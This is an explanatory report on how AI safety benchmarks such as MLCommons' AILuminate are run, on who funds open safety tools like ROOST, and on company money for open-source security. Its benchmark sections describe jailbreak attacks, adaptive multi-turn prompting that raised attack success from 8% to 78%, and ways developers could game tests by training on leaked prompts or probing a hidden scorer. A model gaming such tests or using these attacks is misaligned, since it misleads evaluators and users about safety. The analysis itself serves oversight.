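MLCommons deals with part of the problem by grading models relative to a reference system. It divides a model's violation rate by that of the reference, which in the first AILuminate release was the weaker of the two best-scoring small open models. If the reference has a violation rate of 4%, a model with the same rate is graded Good. If the reference improves to 2%, that model is graded Fair, and at 1% it is graded Poor. A judge that is too strict with every model also raises the reference's rate, so some of the error cancels out. However, grades from different years can be compared only if the reference has stayed the same. Only Excellent has a fixed limit, which is 0.1%, or 12 violations in 12,000 prompts. The charity's 200 messages are too few to show that a model meets this limit, since a single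 failure would already be 0.5%.

Even the system being tested may differ from one test to the next. Ghosh and colleagues tested some models through an API, so a difference in results between a closed and an open-weight model could come from the provider's filters. Closed models can also change between runs. François and colleagues list protection from unexpected model updates as an advantage of open tools and models.

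Comparisons between versions of the same benchmark can fail for all these reasons at once. Attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers by 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark and by 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues reject the conclusion that models had become much harder to jailbreak, because they had changed the models, prompts, attacks and judge between versions.

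### Public questions and hidden ones

A safety test becomes less reliable once its prompts are published, because they can end up in the training data of later models. A company may pick them up by accident when it collects web pages, or include them deliberately to get a better score. The model may then refuse those exact prompts but still answer the same requests when they are worded differently. But if MLCommons kept all its prompts secret, developers couldn't check whether they were sensible or use them to find faults before releasing a model.

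MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 English prompts at random from the same pool, one for practice and one for the official test. Because the sets are alike, a model should do about equally well on both. If a model gave violating responses to 1% of the practice prompts and 4% of the official ones, it would very probably have been tuned to the practice set. Ghosh and colleagues also describe a reserve of unused prompts that MLCommons can rotate into the official test.

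MLCommons' *Technical Users* page offers the benchmark in four versions.

| Version | Prompts | Scorer | Can results appear under MLCommons' name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, free to reuse | Open model such as Llama Guard | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 for practice | Open model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 for practice | MLCommons' private scorer | No |
| Official | 12,000, secret | MLCommons' private scorer | Yes |

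A small team can run the demo on its own computer, but a score from Llama Guard isn't comparable with an official one. Sources disagree about where the 1,200 demo prompts come from. *Technical Users* describes them as a sample of the official test, while Ghosh and colleagues say that the public prompts are a tenth of the practice set. If *Technical Users* is right, a tenth of the official test, which is meant to be secret, is public.

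The scorer is secret too. Ghosh and colleagues explain that a developer who had it could use it as a filter on a model, which would then get a perfect grade without being perfectly safe. The online practice test weakens this protection somewhat, because a company that submitted many slightly different versions of its model could learn which responses pass without seeing how the scorer works.

Running a hidden test also means showing the questions to whoever runs the model, which for a closed model is the company being tested. The jailbreak benchmark covers only open-weight models, both because they let MLCommons control who keeps the data and because closed providers' terms may forbid such attacks. The prompts still went through an outside hosting company, Together AI, and the number of models tested fell from ten to eight when Together AI changed its catalogue.

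When test questions are hidden, outsiders have to trust the organisation that holds them, and MLCommons has ties to the companies it grades. People from Nvidia, Google and Meta helped write AILuminate, and MLCommons gave companies that had sponsored the work the option to be included in the first published results. None of this shows that it favoured anyone, and involving the industry brings in expertise that a small nonprofit would struggle to pay for. But anyone who suspects a hidden test of bias needs an auditor to check it, whereas they could read a public test's questions themselves.

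MLCommons withholds the attacks used in the jailbreak benchmark, partly because they could help attackers, but says authorised auditors and researchers can examine the full evidence. One of its own member organisations has already reviewed the attacks. A review by someone with no stake in the results would be more convincing.

MLCommons also relies on rules for AILuminate. A developer may not train a model to avoid the benchmark's topics selectively, and any system it advertises with a grade must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one tested. MLCommons can permanently ban a system for breaking the rules. It checks compliance through technical measures and periodic declarations from developers.

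### Safety or general ability?

A test can measure the wrong thing even if it is secret, large and well scored. A model could answer both sample questions in Inspect's Sally-Anne example without understanding false beliefs. One is about a sweater that Hannah moved herself, so she has no false belief about it, and a model can answer correctly by keeping track of the sweater. The other asks where some boots were at the beginning, which requires only memory. Both may be control questions.

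Cisco (2026), which runs its own security leaderboard for language models, cites meta-analyses in which scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. If models rank in almost the same order on safety as on mathematics and coding, the safety scores add little information. A company could then present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety.

The jailbreak benchmark provides weak evidence of this pattern. Attacks raised the rate of unsafe answers by about 21 percentage points on average among the three models with up to 31 billion parameters. The average across all eight models was 7.57 points, so the five larger models must have averaged about zero. Eight models are too few to separate the effect of size from everything else their makers did differently, and Maple and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

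A safety test can still be useful if its scores correlate with capability. Recognising a disguised harmful request takes some intelligence, so a more capable model may really be safer in that respect. But the correlation doesn't show whether the model would also behave well where ability doesn't help or makes it more dangerous.

Weak models can also look safe because they don't understand the question. In a pilot for AILuminate, researchers showed models pictures with text, such as a bottle of bleach and the question "Should I drink this?" Commercial systems gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time and open ones up to 14%. But some open systems avoided unsafe answers only because they had misunderstood the request. Misunderstanding may also explain why three large models in the jailbreak benchmark gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may have been unable to decode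 the disguised prompts, or they may have recognised the attacks, or the judge may have failed to decode their replies. Maple and colleagues can't tell which, and they recommend reading safety scores next to capability scores, because a system that does nothing also gives no unsafe answers.

### When rivals test each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in early summer 2025 and published the findings that August. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* lists a collaboration with OpenAI among Petri's early uses. A rival has good reason to look for faults, which makes its findings more believable than a company's tests of its own models. But because the rival's models will be tested too, it may soften its criticism. Two companies testing each other also can't produce a common ranking unless they agree on the tests and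 the scoring.

Conversations with an auditor avoid some limits of a fixed list of questions. In a study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval kept adjusting its prompts to the model, and their success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps, whereas a fixed list would have recorded only the 8%. Readers can also see from a transcript whether the model deceived the user or got confused, which they couldn't tell from a percentage. Capability can still distort the result, because a more capable model is more likely to realise that it is being tested.

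Petri is free to download, so open-source developers can reuse the method. Developers who release open-weight models could swap seed instructions with another group and run them on each other's models before release. They wouldn't need a special agreement, because anyone can download the weights. None of the licences for the eight open-weight models in the jailbreak benchmark prohibited benchmarking, so the models' makers could not have blocked publication. Outsiders may need a company's permission to attack a closed model in the same way, which OpenAI and Anthropic could grant each other.

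The charity could write twenty seed instructions, including one about a tenant who grows more desperate over several messages, and rerun them after each round of training. It would have to pay for the computing power that the auditor and judge use. Somebody on the team should also read the transcripts, because automated judges often get things wrong. Reading twenty conversations would take perhaps an afternoon.

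## Who pays for shared safety tools, and why?

The tenants' charity can download Inspect, garak and several classifiers for free, but somebody has to pay the people who write and maintain them. The British government pays for Inspect. Many other tools depend on large technology companies and a few foundations.

### Five ways to pay

A company can give money to a nonprofit with several donors and let it decide what to build. ROOST, which helped OpenAI develop gpt-oss-safeguard, works this way. A company can also pay into a fund, such as the AI Safety Fund, that makes grants to researchers. Some companies sponsor a single project, as several did with MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark. Others give in-kind support, such as employees' time, computing credits or free access to a product.

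| Channel | Who decides how to use it | What the donor gives | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled nonprofit (ROOST) | The nonprofit's board and staff | Cash, often with code | Total raised, plans and releases |
| Research fund (AI Safety Fund) | The fund's manager | Cash for grants | Donors, rough total, grant announcements |
| Direct sponsorship (AILuminate) | Sponsor and project, by agreement | Mostly cash | Whatever the two choose to publish |
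| In-kind support (OpenAI's abuse-image classifier) | The donor | Access to a product | Terms of access, seldom the cost |
| Staff time (Discord's work on Osprey) | The employer | Wages | The finished code, seldom the hours |

OpenAI's abuse-image classifier is a recent case of in-kind support. OpenAI announced it on 16 November 2026, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). It looks for images of child sexual abuse that aren't yet in any database. The classifier is free, but organisations have to apply, and OpenAI approves only those that can review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports.

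Staff time is harder to measure. Discord's *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety* mentions "months of engineering work" to separate one of the company's tools from its internal systems, but gives no cost. Companies also lend engineers for shorter jobs. Tech Coalition's *Initiate 2026* (2026) describes a child-safety hackathon at OpenAI's headquarters, the fourth this industry association has held. A hackathon can produce a useful prototype, but someone still has to maintain it.

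### Credits and cash

Suppose a company gives a small open-source project $100,000 in credits for its AI models. The project had already planned to spend $20,000 on those models, so the first $20,000 of credits frees the same amount of cash. The other $80,000 can't pay a maintainer's salary or a security audit. If the project values that extra use at 25 cents on the dollar, the whole gift is worth $40,000 to it:

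$20,000 + 0.25 × $80,000 = $40,000

If a company donates $100,000 in credits and spends 30 cents on computing for every dollar it charges, the donation costs it at most $30,000, and less if some credits expire unused. The company could still truthfully announce a $100,000 donation. A project that builds its software around the donor's models may find it expensive to switch when the credits run out.

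Arcadia Impact's shortage of staff for Inspect Evals shows why this matters, since free model access would not have paid anyone's salary.

In-kind support can also be worth more than its price. For example, most developers couldn't train a classifier on images of child abuse however much cash they had, because the law restricts who may possess such images. Credits and cash therefore have no fixed exchange rate, and a total that combines them is hard to interpret.

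### ROOST

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) launched on 10 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, after Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics incubated it. ROOST said in its launch release (The Manila Times, 2025) that it had raised more than $27 million for its first four years. Its president, Camille François, gives the figure as $28 million in *Launching ROOST*. Either figure averages about $7 million a year.

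It had nine founding partners. Four are companies (Discord, Google, OpenAI and the games company Roblox) and four are foundations or nonprofits (the Knight Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, AI Collaborative and the Project Liberty Institute). The ninth is Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the* (2025) credited the money to "Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others", but neither the launch release nor François's letter breaks it down by donor, so we can't tell from these sources whether the companies gave most of it.

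François insists that ROOST is "not a corporate membership organization". The Tech Coalition is closer to that model. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists board members from Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Snap, TikTok and other companies. ROOST's board is more mixed. In June 2026, ROOST's *Meet Our Team* listed ten directors, two of whom worked for founding companies: Vincent Courson of Google and Clint Smith, Discord's chief legal officer. Smith co-chairs the board with Eli Sugarman of the Hewlett Foundation. The other directors included Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. ROOST has since announced three more, including the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa.

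Company employees are more prominent on the Technical Design Committee, which advises on what to build and how. Its members serve 18-month terms, according to Juliet Shen's *Introducing ROOST's Roadmap & Inaugural Technical Design Committee*. By June 2026, three of the eight worked for Roblox, OpenAI and Discord, and the Roblox engineer was co-chair. The Discord employee, Hailey Elizabeth, had joined the committee while working for the social network Bluesky and later changed jobs. ROOST's project rules deal with such moves by treating contributors as individuals, whoever employs them. The rules also allow partner organisations access to code that isn't public yet.

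ROOST has two main products. Osprey, which Discord built and donated, is a rules engine that applies a safety team's rules to a stream of events, such as logins and new posts. A rule might suspend any account that sends the same link to fifty strangers within an hour of signing up. Coop handles cases that need a person's judgment. It puts flagged posts in a queue, shows reviewers the context, blurs disturbing images and records each decision.

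Coop began as Cove, a start-up's commercial product. ROOST bought the technology in July 2025 with money from philanthropic donors (ROOST, *Coop is now a Digital Public Good*, 2026). Cove had run the software as a service for its customers, so ROOST spent several months rebuilding it for organisations to run themselves. ROOST released a first version in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June. Coop can use detection tools from Google, OpenAI and Meta, and it sends reports directly to NCMEC. In November 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance added it to a registry of more than 250 open projects, including Wikipedia.

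The third part of ROOST's work is a collection of open safety models. By late November 2026 it included gpt-oss-safeguard, Mistral's Shieldstral, a suicide-prevention filter from the Canadian institute Mila, and three models from Roblox. One of the Roblox models moderates voice chat in 30 languages and, according to company figures in PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*, catches 61% of violations at a false-positive rate of 1%.

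### Who uses ROOST's tools

Bluesky is the best-documented user of Osprey. ROOST's *How Bluesky Transformed their Safety Operations with Osprey* reports that the tool processes more than 45 million events on Bluesky each day and triggers over 100,000 enforcement actions. Discord also runs Osprey. Matrix, a decentralised chat network, was still testing it in early 2026, according to *ROOST at FOSDEM 2026*, but by October ROOST's home page listed Matrix as a user.

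The totals are less reliable. When ROOST published its first roadmap, Shen put Osprey's traffic at "hundreds of millions of events per day" at organisations like Bluesky. In July 2026, her *Osprey 1.1.0* put it at more than 50 million a day at organisations like Bluesky and Discord. Usage probably didn't collapse, so she may have been counting different things. Discord also claims that open-source safety tools are used on platforms with more than 360 million users, but that figure measures the size of the platforms and is a poor guide to how many people the tools have protected.

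Coop's users include Notion, which makes office software, and Kyodo, a messaging app with a small team. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) reports that Kyodo pays $260 a month to use Coop, 60% less than the alternatives, which implies they cost about $650. In its first two weeks with Coop, Kyodo found 19 threats to child safety that it would otherwise have missed. Another organisation, which ROOST doesn't name, estimates that it cut its annual spending on safety tools by about 95% by running Coop itself. ROOST chose to publish these success stories, which don't show how many false alarms reviewers had to read or how many organisations tried Coop and gave up.

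Most of these users run platforms where people post or chat, so they aren't typical of developers who build on open-weight models. The tenants' charity has little use for Osprey. It could use Coop to review the about 209 messages its filter flags each month, but Coop currently needs several databases. ROOST plans a simpler version that needs only one. ROOST has ruled out building tools for end users, such as complaint forms, so the charity would still have to make its own.

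### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund mainly pays for research and has less money than ROOST. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund totals more than $10 million and dates from October 2023. The Forum is an industry association for companies that build the most capable models. Four of its founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, contributed to the fund. The other donors are Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and three philanthropic organisations: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the McGovern Foundation. Google, OpenAI, the McGovern Foundation and Eric Schmidt or his organisations have backed both this fund and ROOST.

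The Meridian Institute (a different organisation from Meridian Labs, which maintains Petri) ran the fund at first. In June 2025 it announced that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the money directly since then. Researchers who study the risks of frontier models now depend for these grants on an association of the companies that make the models, with no outside administrator in between. This doesn't show that the Forum favours research convenient to those companies.

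The fund has distributed two rounds of grants. The first began in April 2024, and the Forum advertised further funding opportunities that November. The Forum announced new grantees on 11 December 2025, six months after Meridian's announcement. The rest of the money will go to narrow projects that address what the Forum considers urgent bottlenecks in safety and security research.

The Forum doesn't say how much reached open tools. Its stated aims are to promote responsible development of frontier models, reduce their risks to public safety and security, and enable standardised third-party evaluations. Work on evaluations is most likely to produce something open-source developers can reuse, such as a set of test questions, but a researcher can run a useful evaluation and keep the questions private. Even if the whole $10 million had gone into open tools, that would be about $3.3 million a year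 since October 2023, half of what ROOST has a year.

### Why no firm pays alone

Suppose a safety tool costs $10 million to build and is worth $4 million to each of five firms. Their combined benefit is $20 million, so the tool is worth building. But a firm that paid the full cost would lose $6 million, so none of them would build it alone.

Once the tool is free to download, all five firms can use it whether or not they paid, which makes it a public good. In *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), the economist Paul Samuelson showed that the combined benefit to all users should determine how much of a public good to provide. He also noted that each user has an incentive to understate their own benefit in the hope that others will pay. The figures in the example show how strong this incentive is.

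| Firms that pay | Cost to each payer | Net result for each payer | Net result for each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2.0 million | +$2.0 million | – |
| 4 | $2.5 million | +$1.5 million | +$4 million |
| 3 | $3.3 million | +$0.7 million | +$4 million |
| 2 | $5.0 million | −$1.0 million | +$4 million |
| 1 | $10.0 million | −$6.0 million | +$4 million |

If all five firms agree to pay, any one of them can double its gain by dropping out, because the other four would still gain from continuing. A second firm can then drop out too, but not a third, because the remaining two would lose money and cancel the project. Every firm would therefore like to be one of the two that don't pay, and if they all wait for others to commit, the tool never gets built.

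The firms can avoid this if each promises $2 million on condition that the other four pay as well. Dropping out would then end the project, so no firm would gain by doing it. Such deals are easier to make among five firms than among five hundred. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups provide public goods for themselves more readily than large ones, partly because each member gets a bigger share of the benefit.

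ROOST fits this picture fairly well, since a few large donors announced their support together and anyone can use the tools for free. Platformer noted that Meta, Reddit and Snap weren't among the partners at the launch. But Meta had already given away Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, the software that Coop uses to recognise known abuse images, so it would be unfair to call all three free riders.

The example also counts only the five firms. Suppose the tool is worth only $1.5 million to each of them but $5,000 to each of 2,000 small platforms. The total benefit is $17.5 million, far more than the cost. But the five firms would gain only $7.5 million, so they wouldn't pay for the tool even if they could agree perfectly among themselves. The small platforms would gain $10 million, but collecting contributions from 2,000 organisations is hard when all of them can get the tool for free. A foundation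 or a government would have to cover the gap. François describes ROOST's philanthropic partners as joining forces to address "a market failure around safety technology", and they paid for Coop before it had any results to show.

Companies have mostly given away tools they already had. Olson observed that one member of a group will sometimes provide a public good alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. That is much more likely once the tool exists. Discord had to build Osprey for itself anyway, so it only had to pay for the extra months of engineering needed to share it. If that work cost $1 million and Discord expected $1.5 million in benefits from it, going ahead would make sense even if no other company contributed. Roblox's models also came from its own operations, and gpt-oss-safeguard grew out of a tool that OpenAI uses internally.

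The same reasoning helps explain which tools are still missing. Shen reports "repeated pleas" from users for an openly licensed classifier that can detect new child-abuse images. *ROOST in Review* (François, 2025) likewise found that some of the most urgently needed open components for child safety were unavailable. OpenAI's classifier now meets part of the need, but only for organisations that the company approves. Besides money, the obstacles include legal limits on the training data and the danger that offenders could use an open classifier to learn how to evade it.

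### What else companies might gain

Companies tend to describe their own gifts in flattering terms, so it makes sense to compare their statements with their actions. The sums are small for the largest donors. Platformer cited a forecast that big technology companies would invest more than $320 billion in AI in 2025, and ROOST's four-year budget is less than 0.01% of that. Even a modest benefit could therefore justify a donation, and companies could have several motives at once.

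Discord's practical reasons have the best support. It used Smyte, a start-up that scanned content for spam and abuse, until Twitter bought the company in 2018 and cut off its clients about half an hour after announcing the deal. Discord then had to build its own tools. An open-source tool protects it from a repeat, because no buyer can withdraw the copies that people already have. Discord says it has also brought ROOST's improved version of Osprey back into its own systems, so it benefits from other people's work. It adds that abusers who get established on poorly protected small services later turn up on large ones, a reason that applies to any big platform.

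Selling complementary products is a familiar motive in open-source software. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002), compared a company that gives away code to sell related services with one that gives away razors to sell blades. The comparison fits some of the smaller firms around ROOST, such as Musubi, which sells a managed version of Coop and has contributed a classifier to the model collection. It also fits Microsoft, which built its free attack tool PyRIT into its paid Azure platform. The motive explains much less about Discord and Roblox, which earn money from chat and games. OpenAI and Google could benefit if developers who use their free detection tools later buy other services, but ROOST's published figures don't show that this has happened.

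Companies may also want to protect their reputations, and a scandal at one platform can make parents and advertisers suspicious of others. Engadget's *Roblox, Discord, OpenAI and Google found new child safety group* mentioned a 2024 Bloomberg Businessweek report that Roblox itself had a "pedophile problem". ROOST's early focus on child safety fits a concern for reputation, but it would also make sense for donors who cared only about children, so it doesn't show which motive they had. Roblox's release of three models in August 2026, a year and a half after the launch publicity, is somewhat more informative, because it suggests that the company wanted more than brief good press.

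A donor might also hope that its own format becomes the standard. Osprey gives Discord some of this advantage, because other platforms that adopt it must write their rules in a language Discord designed, and any improvements they make will suit Discord's systems. For classifiers, however, ROOST is working on a translation layer called Pigeon that would let developers swap one open-weight safety model for another. If Pigeon works, OpenAI and Mistral will find it harder to keep users through their input formats alone. ROOST also leaves content rules to each platform, so its donors can't use it to spread a single definition of harm.

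The last motive is to head off regulation, and the timing gives some reason to suspect it. The AI Safety Fund appeared in October 2023, just before the UK hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, and ROOST launched at the Paris summit while American politicians were pressing for child-safety laws. But summits are convenient places to announce things, and the donors quoted in François's letter don't use ROOST to argue against new laws. Bluesky even says the tools will help small platforms meet regulatory requirements. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* similarly presents open-source software as the way most of the internet will comply with rules on protecting children. Coop would weaken a company's case against those rules, because lawmakers can answer the complaint that small firms couldn't afford to comply by pointing to a free tool.

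## What has company money done for open-source security?

Technology companies began pooling money for the security of ordinary open-source software more than ten years before ROOST launched. The money is meant to help maintainers, who often work without pay. This longer record makes it easier to see what company funding can buy. The funding faced a severe test in 2026, when AI models began to find flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them.

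### From Heartbleed to Alpha-Omega

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the encryption library behind a large share of secure websites. A computer could test whether a connection was still open by sending the server a short message, which the server would send back. The sender also stated the message's length, and OpenSSL didn't verify it. An attacker could send a single byte, claim it was 64,000 bytes long, and receive thousands of bytes from the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

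At the time, OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations, plus income from contracts, and one person worked on it full time. Later that month the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, started the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, each promised $100,000 a year for three years. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and supported other neglected projects.

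In 2020 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another Linux Foundation body, took over this work, and it now publishes guidance and develops security tools. Alpha-Omega, a fund that Google and Microsoft first backed in 2022, had made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million in total by March 2026, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). That averages roughly $290,000 per grant and $5 million a year, which is somewhat less than ROOST's annual budget.

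AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business and one of the donors, lists what the grants achieved in 2025. The Rust Foundation finished introducing Trusted Publishing on crates.io, the site where Rust programmers share code. Trusted Publishing gives a project's build system a temporary credential for each release, so there is no permanent key for an attacker to steal. The Python Software Foundation improved malware detection and account security on PyPI, the equivalent site for Python. Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, fixed two high-severity flaws. The operating system FreeBSD moved to a version of OpenSSL supported until 2030.

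These improvements are specific, and outsiders can check most of them. The work on crates.io and PyPI probably matters most, because an attacker who steals an account there can spread malicious code to everyone who installs that account's packages. But AWS chose the examples, and they can't show how many attacks the grants prevented or what the projects would have done without the money.

### From worthless reports to too many good ones

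A language model can write a convincing report of a nonexistent security flaw in seconds, and a maintainer may need hours to disprove it. Projects that pay for reports are especially exposed because senders lose nothing by guessing. cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, permanently ended its paid bounty programme in January 2026. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, had received too many poor AI-generated reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine. By March, some projects had stopped accepting any outside contributions, security director Mark Ryland wrote on the AWS blog.

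The reports then improved. Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that the change came in spring 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected users much stronger models. He said people like Stenberg had reversed their opinion of AI tools for finding flaws. cURL joined an OpenAI programme in June.

Maintainers' workload did not fall as reports improved. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". He blamed duplicates, since people who ran the same AI tools kept sending in flaws that someone else had already found. OpenSSL's team said in August that its security inbox was receiving roughly 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine. Someone has to read every message, but some are only questions, so the total isn't a count of new flaws.

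A valid report also takes more work to handle than a false one. A maintainer can close a false report once the mistake is clear, but a real flaw needs a patch that doesn't break other software, then tests, a release and usually a public warning. Until users install the patch, anyone else who finds the flaw can exploit it.

Software can do part of the sorting. The security company Trail of Bits, which works with OpenAI, found that even simple AI tools are good at spotting duplicates by comparing new reports with open ones. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that judging severity is harder, because models tend to rate everything as critical unless they have clear criteria. False positives fell dramatically when Trail of Bits used the security documentation of PyCA, a group of Python encryption projects. OpenSSF has since added a guide to using AI to find and fix flaws,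 which the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources* announced in November 2026.

### Cash, credits and staff time

On 17 March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money. The total is more than half of what Alpha-Omega had granted in its first four years. The seven donors belong to five corporate groups, because Microsoft owns GitHub and Google DeepMind is part of Google. AWS said it gave $2.5 million, exactly a fifth of the total, so the five groups may have contributed equally.

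In the announcement, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, said of the work that AI tools were causing for security teams, "Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem." He also praised OpenSSF for having the resources to help maintainers sort and process reports. His point about funding is easy to believe, since money alone doesn't enable someone who has never worked on the Linux kernel to repair it safely.

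Companies also offered help other than cash. GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund added $5.5 million in "Azure credits and funding", according to ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports*, which doesn't separate the two. ITPro also wrote that Google would provide Big Sleep and CodeMender, two AI tools for finding and fixing flaws. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026) were more cautious in Google's own post, *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*. They described how both tools protect Google's systems, and offered open-source projects a form to express interest in a third tool, Sec-Gemini.

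The programmes that followed rely much more on access to models than on cash.

| Programme | Cash | Access, staff time or other help | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 grants | $12.5 million | Separate offers from GitHub and Google | Projects that Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF support |
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | $4 million in donations | Up to $100 million in credits for Claude Mythos Preview | About 200 organisations that Anthropic selects |
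| Patch the Planet (OpenAI and Trail of Bits) | None announced for projects | An engineer for a week, six months of ChatGPT Pro, credits | Open-source projects that apply and are chosen |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders (OpenAI) | None announced for open-source projects | $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support | Operators of essential services, first in the US |
| Akrites (Linux Foundation) | Seed money from Alpha-Omega, and members' contributions | Members' engineers | Critical open-source projects |

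Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 and gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview, a model it had held back from the public because it was good at finding and exploiting flaws. At the launch, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The donations may include Anthropic's share of the March grants, so adding the donations to those grants could count some money twice.

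In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in June. Each has to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and Anthropic estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A typical volunteer project wouldn't qualify on its own, but it may still benefit because Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reports what it finds. Anthropic also plans to prioritize maintainers of critical open-source software in later rounds.

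OpenAI's Daybreak, launched in May 2026, also lets approved defenders use its models. OpenAI limits its specialised security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to users it trusts. Patch the Planet is the part of Daybreak for open-source projects. An engineer from Trail of Bits asks the maintainers what help they want, then uses OpenAI's models to look for flaws, checks each one by hand and writes patches. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) promises that maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to disclose the flaws. A week of the engineer's time probably helps most projects more than the ChatGPT subscription does, because maintainers are short of skilled help.

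OpenAI's $1 billion pledge of September 2026 is meant to help water utilities, electricity companies, local governments, community banks and nonprofits use its security tools, rather than open-source maintainers. Reports describe the sum differently. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools*, wrote that OpenAI would spend $1 billion on subsidising access. The Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), described $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support. If OpenAI values the access at its normal prices, the pledge will cost it much less than $1 billion. Open-source maintainers could benefit indirectly if a water company's staff find a flaw in a shared library and send a patch, but the staff might only send another report for maintainers to handle.

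Other companies see a business opportunity in the flood of flaws. IBM and Red Hat committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to Lightwell, which repairs the exact versions of open-source packages that its business customers use. The security company Chainguard leads Athena, whose members pool the flaws they find and receive privately repaired software before the flaws become public. Both programmes promise to send fixes back to the original projects. IBM also offers part of Lightwell free to universities and charities, but the $5 billion is a business investment and shouldn't be counted as a donation. Infosecurity Magazine counted at least five such initiatives in two months, including Akrites and Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance.

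### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Companies usually announce how many flaws their models have found, but maintainers care more about how many have been fixed, which is a much smaller number.

| | Reported to maintainers | Fixed in the original project | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, by 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic, by 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |
| Patch the Planet, running total | 2,055 | 472 | 23% |

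The May figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard, which Coopersmith (2026) quoted on a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) has since updated the dashboard. By November, the share of flaws with a patch had doubled, but the number without one had nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Between May and November, Anthropic reported between six and seven new flaws for every one that maintainers fixed.

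The largest number on the dashboard, far above 5,087, is the 37,966 "candidates" that Anthropic's models had produced by November. These are possible flaws that may not have been checked. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real. That rate doesn't apply to all the candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to the findings that look most serious. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "real" includes duplicates and flaws the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

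Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without outside review, and warns that some may be false. Some maintainers ask for unreviewed reports, perhaps because they would rather have an early warning than wait for a security firm. On a project with one or two volunteers, checking the reports could take the time they need to write patches.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Many reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic can miss those fixes. Finally, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that its model was "adding to an already-overloaded security ecosystem". Some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

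The first explanation is now much weaker, because by November maintainers had had the reports in the May total for more than five months. Even if all 629 patches were for those 1,596 flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known fix. Unannounced patches and duplicate reports could explain part of the gap, and Anthropic did remove many duplicates from its totals in November, but the two would have to be extremely common to explain most of it.

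Patch the Planet has a better rate, although the comparison isn't entirely fair. Its projects applied to take part, so their maintainers were ready for the work, and the total of 2,055 may include ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. Its engineers also write patches, which makes a real difference. Maintainers had accepted 472 (70%) of the 679 patches in the running total on the Trail of Bits website, and another 1,376 flaws were still waiting for a patch. Although the programme is built around fixing flaws, it finds them about three times as fast as its engineers can repair them.

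Some maintainers can fix flaws very quickly. When Trail of Bits privately reported a group of problems in aiohttp, a Python networking library, its maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. Mozilla, which has a paid security team, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox 150. Business customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product for scanning code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes their speed largely to their working on their own code. These cases suggest that open-source projects lack people who know the code and have time to work on it. Better models can help such people, but free subscriptions don't give projects more of them.

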